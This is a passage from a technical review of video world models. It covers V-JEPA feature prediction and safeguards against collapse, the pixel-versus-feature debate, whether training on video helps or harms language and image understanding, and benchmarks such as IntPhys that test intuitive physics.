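and covers only the missing positions. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute errors. The symbols $\mathrm{sg}$ and $\bar\theta$ mark two safeguards against a failure called collapse.

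*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) presented the original V-JEPA, which hides about 90 percent of each clip. It hides the same regions in every frame, because otherwise the network could copy the missing content from a neighbouring frame. V-JEPA 2 keeps this scheme. The network therefore mostly fills in missing parts of an event rather than forecasting the future from the past alone.

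Hwang and colleagues instead trained their 1.7-billion-parameter language model to predict the next visual vector in the sequence, and found no advantage in using captions as the target. They measured the error by cosine distance, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. The patches of a frame come row by row, so much of the model's task is to complete a frame from the patches it already has.

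Feature prediction avoids blurred pictures because the network doesn't have to generate pixels. The features can record that the ball hit the post and bounced, without the position of each blade of grass. But if they also record which way the ball went, the predictor still has to give a single answer, and the one that minimizes absolute error is again a median. *VJEPA* (2026), a variational version of the method, addresses this by learning a probability distribution over future features. V-JEPA 2 doesn't learn such a distribution, so it avoids the averaging problem only for details that its encoder leaves out.

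### Collapse

In feature prediction, the network produces its own target instead of taking it from the footage, as pixel prediction does. The network can therefore collapse, meaning that the encoder outputs the same vector for every clip and the predictor outputs that vector too. The loss is then zero even though the encoder has learned nothing.

Suppose the prediction for some feature is 2 and the target is 6. Ordinary training would change the parameters to move the two numbers towards each other, and over many clips this would make all features alike. The stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, removes the most direct route to that outcome by treating the 6 as fixed, so that training adjusts only the prediction.

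The other safeguard is to let a slowly changing copy of the encoder produce the targets. After each training step, the program updates the copy's parameters by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ just below 1, so the copy is a moving average of the encoder's recent versions.

Neither device makes collapse impossible, since a constant output would still give a loss of zero. Bardes and colleagues suggest why training doesn't collapse. If the predictor is always close to the best possible one, the encoder can lower the loss only by giving the predictor more information about the clip. A target that changes slowly may keep the predictor that close. They call this a hypothesis, and their mathematical argument covers a simplified case with one-dimensional features.

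Other researchers have replaced these devices with a penalty on the features. *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2024) uses a variance and covariance penalty to discourage features that hardly vary or that duplicate each other. *LeJEPA* (2025) penalizes the features in a batch for departing from a bell curve of the same width in every direction. A constant output has no width, so it incurs a large penalty.

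*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied the bell-curve penalty to video. It trains an encoder to give similar vectors to different crops of the same clip, without a second copy of the encoder, a predictor or a stop-gradient, and discards 95 percent of the tokens during training. When both were trained on the same small set of clips, it matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at sizes up to about 300 million parameters, with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. But because the crops all cover the same moments, the encoder never has to predict what comes next.

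In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that LeJEPA's features don't reach the intended bell curve in practice and argued that the requirement is too strict. With a looser requirement, they matched LeJEPA's accuracy on photographs in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This is evidence against the particular shape LeJEPA prescribes, but not against penalising features for a lack of spread.

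### One model for text and video

A model that learns from both text and frames has two losses, in different units. Tong and colleagues add them together with fixed weights:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{LM}} L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{flow}} L_{\text{flow}}$$

They set the text weight $\lambda_{\text{LM}}$ to 1 and the flow-matching weight $\lambda_{\text{flow}}$ to 3, mainly to keep training stable. Each loss's contribution to the total also depends on its size, so these weights don't mean that video matters three times as much as text. If the text loss were 2.4 and the flow loss 0.8, for example, each would contribute 2.4.

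The two kinds of data also need different rules for attention. A word must not draw on later words, since the model could then simply read the answer. The patches of a frame have no such order, because the program removes the noise from all of them at once. They also need information about each other. Otherwise the left half of the picture might settle on a ball that went left while the right half settled on one that went right. Tong and colleagues use an attention mask, a table of which positions may draw on which others. For the words "a ball" followed by two frames of two patches each, it works like this:

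| Position | Can draw on |
|---|---|
| "a" | itself |
| "ball" | "a" and itself |
| Either patch of frame 1 | both words and both patches of frame 1 |
| Either patch of frame 2 | both words and all four patches |

Frame 1 can't use information from frame 2, so the model still has to predict events in order. A word after the second frame could use everything before it. The program also picks a separate noise level for each frame, so the model trains on frames of very different clarity. This may help during generation, when the earlier frames are the model's own imperfect output.

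Text and video share the attention step in this model, but each has its own version of the step that processes each vector separately. As a result, only 1.5 billion of the 2.3 billion parameters are active for any token. Separating this step improved text prediction, image generation and answers to questions about images compared with a fully shared network.

The ordering rule seems to do an encoder little harm. Kuhn and colleagues trained theirs with the same frame-by-frame mask and found no measurable loss of accuracy. The rule also reduces computation on live video, since a new frame doesn't change the features of earlier ones.

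### Generate the pixels or predict the features?

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the networks behind modern image recognition, is the best-known opponent of generating pixels. He led Meta's AI research for years, then left to found AMI, which builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. *V-JEPA 2*, which he co-authored, argues that a model that generates pixels has to use capacity on every leaf of a tree, although nobody could predict the leaves and few tasks depend on them. A model that predicts features can use that capacity for the path of a moving object.

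People who build generators reply that having to predict the detail forces a model to learn. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot produce convincing footage without capturing depth, the persistence of hidden objects and physical contact. Keeping the detail also has a practical advantage, because an encoder that discards it may lose something a later task needs, such as the exact position of a fingertip.

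Bardes and colleagues ran the cleanest test of LeCun's claim. They trained two encoders of about 300 million parameters on the same two million videos, one to predict features and the other to predict pixels. With the encoders frozen, the feature-predicting one scored higher on Kinetics-400 (73.7 percent to 68.6) and on photographs (74.8 to 73.3). The gap was only 0.2 points on Something-Something v2, the benchmark that depends most on motion, and it was equally small on Kinetics-400 when the researchers trained the whole encoder for the task.

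*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen encoders, also of about 300 million parameters, on damaged and incomplete footage and found larger differences. V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version, stayed the most accurate as the damage increased. With many blocks of the video blanked out, it still recognised 46.1 percent of actions, against 2.7 percent for VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching video with text. Both V-JEPA versions also beat VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor, at recognising pretended actions such as pouring from an empty jug, and the feature predictors did far better in a robot simulation. The models had already been trained, on different data, but the first V-JEPA did about as well as V-JEPA 2 despite being trained on a tenth of the footage or less, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the result.

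However, the pixel predictors in both studies had to give a single best guess for each hidden patch, which produces blurred averages. Modern generators use flow matching or a similar method, and neither study included one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models, including the modern open video generator WAN 2.1, on the same 7,500 synthetic videos to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. WAN 2.1 had an average error of 12.2 percent with 1.3 billion parameters and 9.3 percent with 14 billion. VideoMAEv2 had an average error of 15.4 percent with 1 billion parameters, and the original V-JEPA had 28.1 percent with 0.6 billion. A copy of the WAN 2.1 network that started from random parameters hardly improved, so the pretraining mattered.

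The researchers take this as suggestive evidence for the generative objective, but the comparison can't isolate the objective's effect because WAN 2.1 was also larger and was trained on different data, with text descriptions. The task also suited WAN 2.1, because the output was a video of distances. V-JEPA's poor result may partly reflect the model's age or the set-up. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured depth with frozen encoders of about 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2 did slightly better than VideoMAEv2 on street scenes and slightly worse indoors.

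*InternVideo-Next* (CVPR 2026) combines the two approaches. In the first stage, the network reconstructs hidden pixels and learns to match the features of SigLIP, an image encoder trained with captions. In the second stage, it predicts features from a frozen copy of the first-stage encoder, and these targets can't collapse because the copy never changes.

The researchers added and removed parts of this design in an encoder of about 90 million parameters:

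| Training | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| SigLIP features only | 70.7% | 32.1% |
| Both, with a simple pixel decoder | 69.8% | 31.8% |
| Both, with a diffusion decoder | 74.2% | 35.4% |
| Complete first stage | 75.8% | 36.9% |
| First stage, then feature prediction | 76.9% | 56.9% |

The simple decoder turns each predicted vector into pixels in a single linear step, so the vector has to contain nearly final pixel values. This left less room for meaning, and adding pixels to the SigLIP target made the scores slightly worse. The diffusion decoder removes noise in steps, much as flow matching does, and can supply detail that the vector doesn't specify. With this decoder, pixel prediction clearly helped. LeCun's objection therefore seems to apply more to predicting a single best guess than to predicting pixels.

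Feature prediction produced by far the largest gain on motion, 20 points, which supports LeCun's side. But that gain depended on the pixel stage. When the researchers took the second-stage targets from SigLIP 2 instead of their own first-stage encoder, the motion score was only 45.7 percent. A version of the model with about 300 million parameters scored 88.4 percent on Kinetics-400 and 73.0 on Something-Something v2, compared with 83.3 and 72.0 for V-JEPA 2 under the same conditions. Part of the Kinetics-400 gap probably comes from SigLIP's captions, which V-JEPA 2 did not use.

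Other recent work also combines the two approaches. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) trains an encoder to rebuild frames and to make the next frame easy to predict, then trains a diffusion model on the resulting latents. Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, use flow matching to generate SigLIP 2 features instead of pixels. Like a pixel generator, their model can represent several possible futures, but it doesn't have to predict every visual detail.

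## Does video help or harm language and image understanding?

A model that predicts both text and video frames uses many of the same parameters for both. Training on frames may therefore overwrite some of what the model has learned about language, which researchers call interference. It may also improve the model's performance on text or still images, which they call transfer.

### Adding footage to a fixed amount of text

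To test for interference, Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and three others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. For one of the three, the added data was raw video. Another received images with captions from the web, and the last received both of these along with video annotated with actions. The multimodal models had 2.3 billion parameters. They then measured each model's perplexity on unseen web text and on Notes, an in-house collection that resembles the training text less.

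Of the three additions, raw video gave the lowest perplexity on both collections and captioned images gave the highest. The model with video predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model did, but it was slightly worse on Notes. The full mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model.

So training on half a trillion tokens of video did almost no damage to the model's ability to predict text. But the models with visual data processed about twice as many tokens as the text-only model, using roughly twice the computation. The comparison shows that a model can learn language while also training on video, but not whether video is a better use of computation than more text. Testing that would have required training a model on 1.04 trillion tokens of text, which would very probably have predicted text better than any of the four. Perplexity is also a narrow measure, because a model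 can predict ordinary sentences well and still fail at arithmetic.

In a separate set of runs, Tong and colleagues compared models at equal computation. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, a model trained on text and visual data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model, and 23.7 against 23.8 on Notes. If that budget covers text and visual tokens together, the multimodal model learned language equally well from much less text. However, the researchers calculate the budget from parameters and tokens without separating the two kinds of token, so the figures are hard to interpret. By contrast, Wu and colleagues estimated that their image-trained models needed 4.7 to 16.9 percent more computation.

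Tong and colleagues also trained a grid of models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text and image tokens, using still images from Shutterstock rather than video. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on web text and slightly worsened it on Notes, much as video had. Adding text to a fixed number of images had a larger effect and consistently improved the pictures the model generated. The researchers suggest that more text helps the model understand written prompts, so it generates pictures that match them more closely.

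### Why captions may do more harm than footage

Captioned images hurt text prediction more than raw video did, even though captions are text. Tong and colleagues think the captions themselves are the problem. Few web pages read like a list of captions, so training on hundreds of billions of tokens of captioned images shifts some of a model's predictions towards that style. Raw video can't cause this shift because it contains no text.

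To test this, they took 100,000 samples from the web training text and from each of three caption collections, embedded each sample with an 8-billion-parameter model, and averaged the vectors for each collection. Captions from the web were closest to the training text, at a cosine distance of 0.196, followed by Shutterstock's captions at 0.215 and captions written by the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL at 0.286. The two more distant collections also worsened perplexity more, especially on Notes. The machine-written captions were bound to be unusual, because the prompt asked for one or two dense sentences that did not begin with "A", "An" or "The".

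Three collections are too few to establish the explanation, and the Shutterstock collection also has different pictures. The machine-written captions did improve the model's answers to questions about images. A developer may therefore have to choose between better text prediction and better image understanding, or mix in enough ordinary text to limit the shift.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) helps narrow down the cause with another experiment on still images. The researchers reversed the examples in which a model had to describe a picture, so that the caption came first and the model had to produce the picture. Text loss rose with both tokenizers they tested, so learning to describe pictures seems to help with text. This doesn't contradict Tong and colleagues, because the captions stayed in the data and only their position changed, but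 it suggests that the wording of captions is a more likely cause than the task of captioning.

The timing of captioned images in training also matters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) compares schedules for introducing them to models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens. Spreading the images thinly over a long period (early fusion) gave lower loss on text, while concentrating them near the end (late fusion) gave lower loss on captions. To match late fusion on captions, early fusion needed about 39 billion extra caption tokens in the smaller model but only 23 billion in the larger one, and its advantage on text was the same at both sizes. If this trend continues, mixing in visual data from the start makes more sense for larger models.

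### Competition inside the network

Interference also depends on how much of the network the two kinds of data share. When Tong and colleagues used the same network for text and visual tokens, perplexity was 15.93. Giving each kind of token its own feed-forward layers reduced it to 15.13, with no extra computation per token. Changing the visual encoder to SigLIP 2 reduced it to 15.06, and replacing the fixed division with a mixture of experts reduced it to 12.49. They conclude that the competition between vision and language is largely solvable.

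The last of these reductions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mixture of experts has many more total parameters, and those help with text whether or not the model also learns from images. In the runs at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, switching to a mixture of experts lowered the text-only model's perplexity from 13.6 to 12.0, but the multimodal model's only from 13.3 to 12.3. The multimodal model went from slightly ahead to slightly behind, so the extra capacity did not remove the competition.

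Tong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens, half of them text and a quarter video. They counted how often each expert processed text and how often it processed images. Most experts came to specialise in text, particularly in the early layers. Experts for images, or for both, became more common in the later layers. The model used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them, which helps explain why training on one task can improve the other.

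Weighting the two losses also involves a trade-off. In one test, the researchers replaced the fixed weights with ones that adjusted during training to balance the contributions of text and vision, which gave the visual loss more influence. The score for matching pictures to prompts rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. That increase in perplexity is small, but larger than the one from adding raw video in the main experiment.

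### Answering questions about images

Raw video does little for image understanding unless the model also learns to connect pictures with words. In experiments with 520 billion tokens of text, Tong and colleagues found that captioned images were essential for answering questions about pictures. The model trained on the full mixture of video, captioned images and annotated actions answered these questions best.

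The researchers then tested whether general data could replace task-specific data. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of this material plus 80 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images or plain text. All of the models trained on a mix answered more accurately than the one trained only on questions and answers. The researchers found the same pattern in navigation, where adding raw video helped more than adding navigation data.

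Video without any words can improve a model's answers to written questions about still images. But plain text, which contains no pictures, also beat the 100-billion-token specialist, so part of the gain must come from variety in general. The specialist may also have been a weak baseline. Collections of such questions are small, and Cambrian-7M, which Tong and colleagues use for fine-tuning, holds about seven million examples. If the specialist trained on that set, it must have gone through the same questions dozens of times. The experiment shows that a developer who has run out of good questions should add video or text instead of repeating them, but not that a token of video is more useful than a token of new questions.

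### Teaching a finished language model to predict video

Most developers already have a language model and would prefer not to start again. Hwang and colleagues studied this situation by mid-training Qwen3-1.7B on 64.4 billion visual tokens of raw video, with no text. They updated both the visual encoder and the language model. The table compares the result with the original model and with the copy that received only the instruction tuning.

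| Average score or test | Original Qwen3-1.7B | Instruction tuning only | Video, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four video benchmarks | not tested | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten image benchmarks | not tested | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Fourteen text benchmarks | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 |

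The model trained on video did better on all four video benchmarks, by 2.9 points on average, and on all ten image benchmarks, by 5.1 points on average. The largest gains were 4.8 points on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos, and 8.2 points on ChartQA, a set of questions about images of charts.

Both tuned models were worse at text than the original, almost entirely in mathematics and reasoning. For the model that had never trained on video, the loss can only have come from the instruction tuning. The tuning data was all images paired with text, and Hwang and colleagues note that other developers have reduced such losses by mixing in plain text. The model trained on video lost somewhat less. One possible reason they give is that it had already adapted to visual tokens, so the tuning had to change it less.

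The 0.9-point advantage on text is too small to support the claim that video improves language. Two tests, GSM8K and BBH, account for more than four-fifths of it, and the average gain on the other twelve is about 0.1 points. BBH scores are also unstable in this set-up. Hwang and colleagues report that two instruction-tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points on BBH, more than twice the gap on that test between the models with and without video. A difference that large on one of fourteen tests moves the average by more than 0.8 points, almost the whole advantage. It is safer to conclude that 64 billion tokens of silent footage did no visible harm to language once both models had gone through the same tuning.

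The evidence for the image gains is stronger. Hwang and colleagues also tuned and tested the model after 30 and 50 percent of the mid-training, and both times its image average was within half a point of the final one. It is therefore unlikely that all three tuning runs were lucky by about five points. An unlucky run for the model without video could still have made the gap look larger than it is.

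### Did the model learn from motion or just from more pictures?

The same intermediate tests raise doubts about what the model learned. After 30 percent of mid-training, or 19.5 billion tokens, the image average had risen by 4.9 points and the video average by 3.1. The remaining 45 billion tokens changed each average by less than half a point. A model that was steadily learning how events unfold should have kept improving for longer, at least on video.

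The pattern of gains suggests the same thing. TempCompass, which tests fine-grained understanding of time, improved by only 1.5 points, the least of the four video benchmarks. Scores on charts, documents and diagrams rose by six to eight points, although these have no motion and make up very little of ordinary YouTube footage. This would make sense if the mid-training mostly taught the language model to read the encoder's vectors, which the model without video had to learn during instruction tuning.

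The training task was also largely spatial, since the model mostly completed frames it had already partly received. Each frame had roughly 576 tokens, and the model predicted only the first from earlier frames alone. For the rest, nearby patches in the same frame were often more useful than earlier frames, because the frames were five seconds apart.

However, simply seeing more frames can't be the whole explanation. Hwang and colleagues also trained versions of the model to predict machine-written captions of the frames:

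| What the model predicted | Video | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no mid-training) | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
| Caption of the current frame | 51.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.5 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| Next visual token | 52.6 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

The version that predicted captions of the current frame also received frames from the clips, yet its image score hardly changed, so what the model had to predict evidently mattered. Predicting the next frame's caption worked about as well as predicting visual tokens, which might mean that looking ahead is useful. But it isn't obvious why looking ahead in a video should help a model read a chart when describing the current frame doesn't. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. For now, it supports the researchers' practical conclusion that captions are unnecessary for this kind of mid-training.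 The caption models' lower text scores are weaker evidence. They scored about 0.6 points below the model without mid-training and 1.5 points below the model that predicted visual tokens. A swing of 11.7 points on BBH would be enough to explain the first gap and a little over half of the second.

A fairly simple experiment would separate the explanations by training one copy of the model on the original clips and another on the same clips with the frames in random order. Both would train on the same pictures, but only the first could learn what tends to follow what. If their scores were equal, the order of events would have contributed nothing. Hwang and colleagues list this control as future work. They also leave open whether more closely spaced frames, longer clips or larger language models would change the result.

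Other work also finds that video can improve image understanding. *Learning Beyond Still Frames*, presented at the ICCV vision conference in 2025, describes a vision-language model whose video training exceeded 100 billion tokens and which achieved leading results on both images and video. The model also uses a new way to process frames, with heavy computation within each frame and light computation between frames, which may explain some of these results.

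### What still images do for language

The most careful tests of whether vision improves language used still images only. In the first of two studies at Tencent, Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The loss applied only to the text. With about 3 billion active parameters, the models averaged 44.8, 45.5, 45.2 and 46.0 percent on 16 text benchmarks, in that order. The model with the most image data scored highest, but it had also trained on 30 percent more tokens than the text-only model. Many of those were text from captions and illustrated documents, which alone could have produced the gain.

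Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, removed this ambiguity. They trained models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, in pairs. One model in each pair received the images. The other received the same examples in the same order, but with every image patch replaced by an identical blank token. Both models therefore read exactly the same text and used the same computation. The researchers expressed the value of the pictures as the relative increase in loss without them:

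$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}$$

For text that accompanied an image, $\Delta$ grew from about 3 percent to 8 percent as computation increased, so the pictures helped more in larger training runs. For plain text, $\Delta$ averaged −0.006 percent and stayed within about 0.13 percent of zero, so the pictures neither helped nor harmed prediction. This result is more informative than a comparison of data mixtures because no difference in text can hide an effect of the images.

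General language benchmarks show almost as little effect from adding images. Across 15 of them, the largest model averaged 46.3 percent when trained with images and 45.8 percent when trained without. At 590 million active parameters, the model trained without images was ahead by about 0.4 points. Differences on individual tests were larger but went in both directions. With images, the largest model scored 4.3 points higher on a test of social common sense and 4.2 points lower on BBH.

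The exception is spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of problems about positions, routes and arrangements, all described in words. The largest model scored 44.3 percent when trained with images and 39.9 percent when trained without them. In one set, the model had to plan how to build a tower of blocks, keeping track of which blocks were free to move. It succeeded 27.6 percent of the time with images and 21.0 percent without. Training on images of stacked objects may help the model keep track of a described stack, as seeing many stacks might help a person.

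Even this gain is uncertain, because each result comes from a single training run and scores fluctuate during training. The largest model's advantage over the model without images was 4.4 points at the end, but it averaged 1.9 points across all 13 checkpoints tested, and at three of them the model without images was very slightly ahead. The benefit was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning. Averaged over training, it was close to zero for spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge. The earlier Tencent study has a similar problem. Its final gap on a spatial test was 5.5 points, but the text-only model's score had dropped 4.3 points since the previous checkpoint.

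Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares a text-only model, a vision-only model and one trained on text, vision and audio, all with equal numbers of parameters and equal computation. Adding vision and audio neither harmed the combined model's language ability nor measurably improved it, but training on text substantially improved its performance on vision and audio. Tong and colleagues saw the same one-sided benefit in their grid of models.

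The boldest claim that visual training improves language comes from work on pictures of text. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared training on images of document pages with training on text extracted from the same documents. The page images gave consistently better results across several models and benchmarks. Extraction discards figures and page layout and can garble equations, so the images contain information that the text lacks. Recordings of lectures with slides or a blackboard might offer some of the same benefit. But most footage contains little writing, and neither Tong and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues found that training on it clearly improved language.

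## Do models learn physics and the order of events from video?

Text can teach a model the laws of physics. Physics textbooks explain that an object dropped from a height $h$ lands after a time $t$, where $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A language model can learn to use this formula without training on footage of anything falling. But to predict what will happen to a particular cup sliding across a table, a model has to judge from the picture how high the table is, how fast the cup is moving and whether anything is in its way.

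A model can have one ability without the other. In the Tencent study that replaced images with blank tokens, images gave almost no benefit on everyday physical knowledge tested in words. A video generator, meanwhile, can seem to predict a scene when it is only following instructions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that if a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model used the dynamics of the scene or just the text prompt.

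Many tests of scene prediction cover concepts that infants learn early, such as object permanence (objects continue to exist when out of sight), continuity (they move along unbroken paths) and solidity (they can't pass through each other). Other tests cover gravity, support, collisions and liquids. Tests of time cover the order of events, how long they last and how fast things move.

### Measuring surprise

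Psychologists show infants two matched events, one of them impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the infants look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Researchers apply this violation-of-expectation test to video models by using prediction error in place of looking time. The model receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the features of the later ones. If $E$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual features, the score for a matched pair of clips is

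$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing gives 50 percent.

The clips have to match because some footage is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics, such as leaves moving in the wind. The IntPhys benchmarks extend this matching to sets of four clips. In one set, a ball rolls along a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes direction. The ball can continue straight only when the path is clear. A model that always predicts straight motion better gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent.

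*LikePhys* (2025) tests video generators slightly differently. It adds the same noise to a possible and an impossible clip and measures how well the model removes it from each. A model that has learned the physics should make smaller errors on the possible clip. Models that answer in text don't predict frames, so researchers ask them which clip is impossible.

### V-JEPA and the first results

The best-known positive result comes from Meta. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the original V-JEPA, which predicts features, with about 630 million parameters. It was trained on ordinary footage and had no training on the tests. It chose correctly in 98 percent of pairs on the first IntPhys benchmark, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab. On IntPhys's private test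 set, it matched or beat human participants on every property.

The researchers also compared a smaller V-JEPA, with about 300 million parameters, to networks of the same design with random parameters:

| Property and benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity, IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Object permanence, InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
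| Support, GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity, GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia, GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

An untrained network has learned nothing about support, so its score of 58.4 percent must come from simple visual differences between the clips. Training did not significantly improve scores on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. V-JEPA was therefore much better at tracking whether an object still existed than at predicting what happens when two objects meet. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model's low frame rate is the main cause, and add that such interactions may be uncommon in the training footage.

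The kind of footage also mattered. A model trained only on Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects, scored close to chance on IntPhys. Tutorial videos gave the best results, and a model trained on just 128 hours of them scored above 70 percent on every property. That model saw the same hours many times, so training it took as much computation as training on the whole collection.

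This study also directly compared V-JEPA with two models that learned mainly from text, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B, which did only slightly better than untrained networks. But their task was harder, because they had to compare two videos and answer in words, while V-JEPA only had to produce two error scores. A low score on the test could mean that a model lacked the physical expectation or that it failed to detect the event.

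VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, also scored near chance, and the researchers attributed V-JEPA's success to predicting features instead. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, weakens that explanation. It reports that Cosmos-Predict1, a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA generator that predicts VAE latents, scored 85.4 percent on the original IntPhys test, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2 percent. Cosmos-Predict1 learned to predict how a video continues, whereas VideoMAEv2 learned to fill in hidden patches with a single best guess. Predicting features may help, but a model can evidently pass this test without doing so.

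### Harder scenes

The first IntPhys benchmark uses very simple rendered scenes. *IntPhys 2* keeps the sets of four clips but adds realistic lighting, shadows, detailed backgrounds and moving cameras. In every scene, an object is out of view for a time, either because something blocks it or because the camera turns away. The main set has 1,012 clips, and another 344 have unpublished answers. Three people rated each clip on its own, and the majority rating counted.

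| | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, unpublished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (0.6 billion parameters) | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (0.6 billion) | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 (4 billion) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (1 billion) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (size undisclosed) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | not tested | 53.8% | 53.2% |
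| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% | 92.4% |

For most models, the main-set figure is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so even these low scores slightly overstate how well the models perform. V-JEPA beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first benchmark but scored slightly below it on this one, which suggests that its earlier success depended on simple scenes.

Limited memory is probably part of the reason. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and objects in *IntPhys 2* often stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. A model can't detect that an object has vanished if the frames that showed it are no longer in its input. Camera movement explains less, since the models also did badly when the camera was still. Small visual changes also affected the language-based models. Bordes and colleagues rendered some scenes three times with differences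 that people hardly notice, and the models often failed to answer all three versions correctly.

A simple shortage of footage is an unlikely explanation for V-JEPA's failure on *IntPhys 2*. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA with 215 million parameters on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, and it scored 50 percent. In the same comparison, a V-JEPA 2 with 654 million parameters, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52 percent. Su and colleagues suggest that models may also need data about a viewer's own actions, because children learn partly by moving things themselves, but their experiment doesn't test that idea.

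Nobody seems to have published an *IntPhys 2* score for a 2026 frontier model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are poor evidence about Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2, because the newer models are far stronger in general.

### Does prediction error measure physics?

A high prediction error can also come from colour, movement or plain difficulty. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a simulated ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling:

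| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | possible | impossible |
| Ball keeps falling | impossible | possible |

They rendered 256 versions of this scene and gave them to the largest V-JEPA 2, which has about 1 billion parameters. On average, its error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, whether or not there was a solid platform underneath. The frames before the two endings were identical, so the model made the same prediction for both, and that prediction was closer to a falling ball than to a resting one.

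Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose an error threshold, then counted every clip with a higher error as impossible. This method correctly classified 81 percent of clips with the opening but only 27 percent of clips with the platform. It counted every clip in which the ball came to rest on the platform as impossible, although that is what the ball should do.

The result is a reason not to use prediction error to detect impossible events in single videos, but it doesn't account for V-JEPA's 98 percent on the first IntPhys benchmark, because a model that only followed the ball's path would score only 50 percent on that benchmark's sets of four clips. The result could explain scores close to 50 percent on *IntPhys 2*, where a model with strong but irrelevant preferences would score about the same as one that was guessing.

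In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) tested whether a model's prediction error rises at the place and time of the violation. They trained a V-JEPA encoder with 86 million parameters on head-camera video of young children and tested an early version on 150 pairs of clips. In 19 pairs, the model was right when they averaged the error over the whole picture but wrong when they counted only the region of the violation, and in 24 pairs the reverse was true. Agreement between the two measures rose to about 89 percent of pairs by the end of training, so the earlier disagreement was partly due to incomplete training.

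They found a similar problem in Su and colleagues' finished model, which is about the same size. Its accuracy on continuity was about 80 percent for the whole picture but 54 percent for the region of the violation, so many of its correct answers must have come from differences elsewhere in the frame. A V-JEPA with 632 million parameters did slightly better on the region alone (73 percent) than on the whole picture (68 percent), which is stronger evidence that it responded to the event itself.

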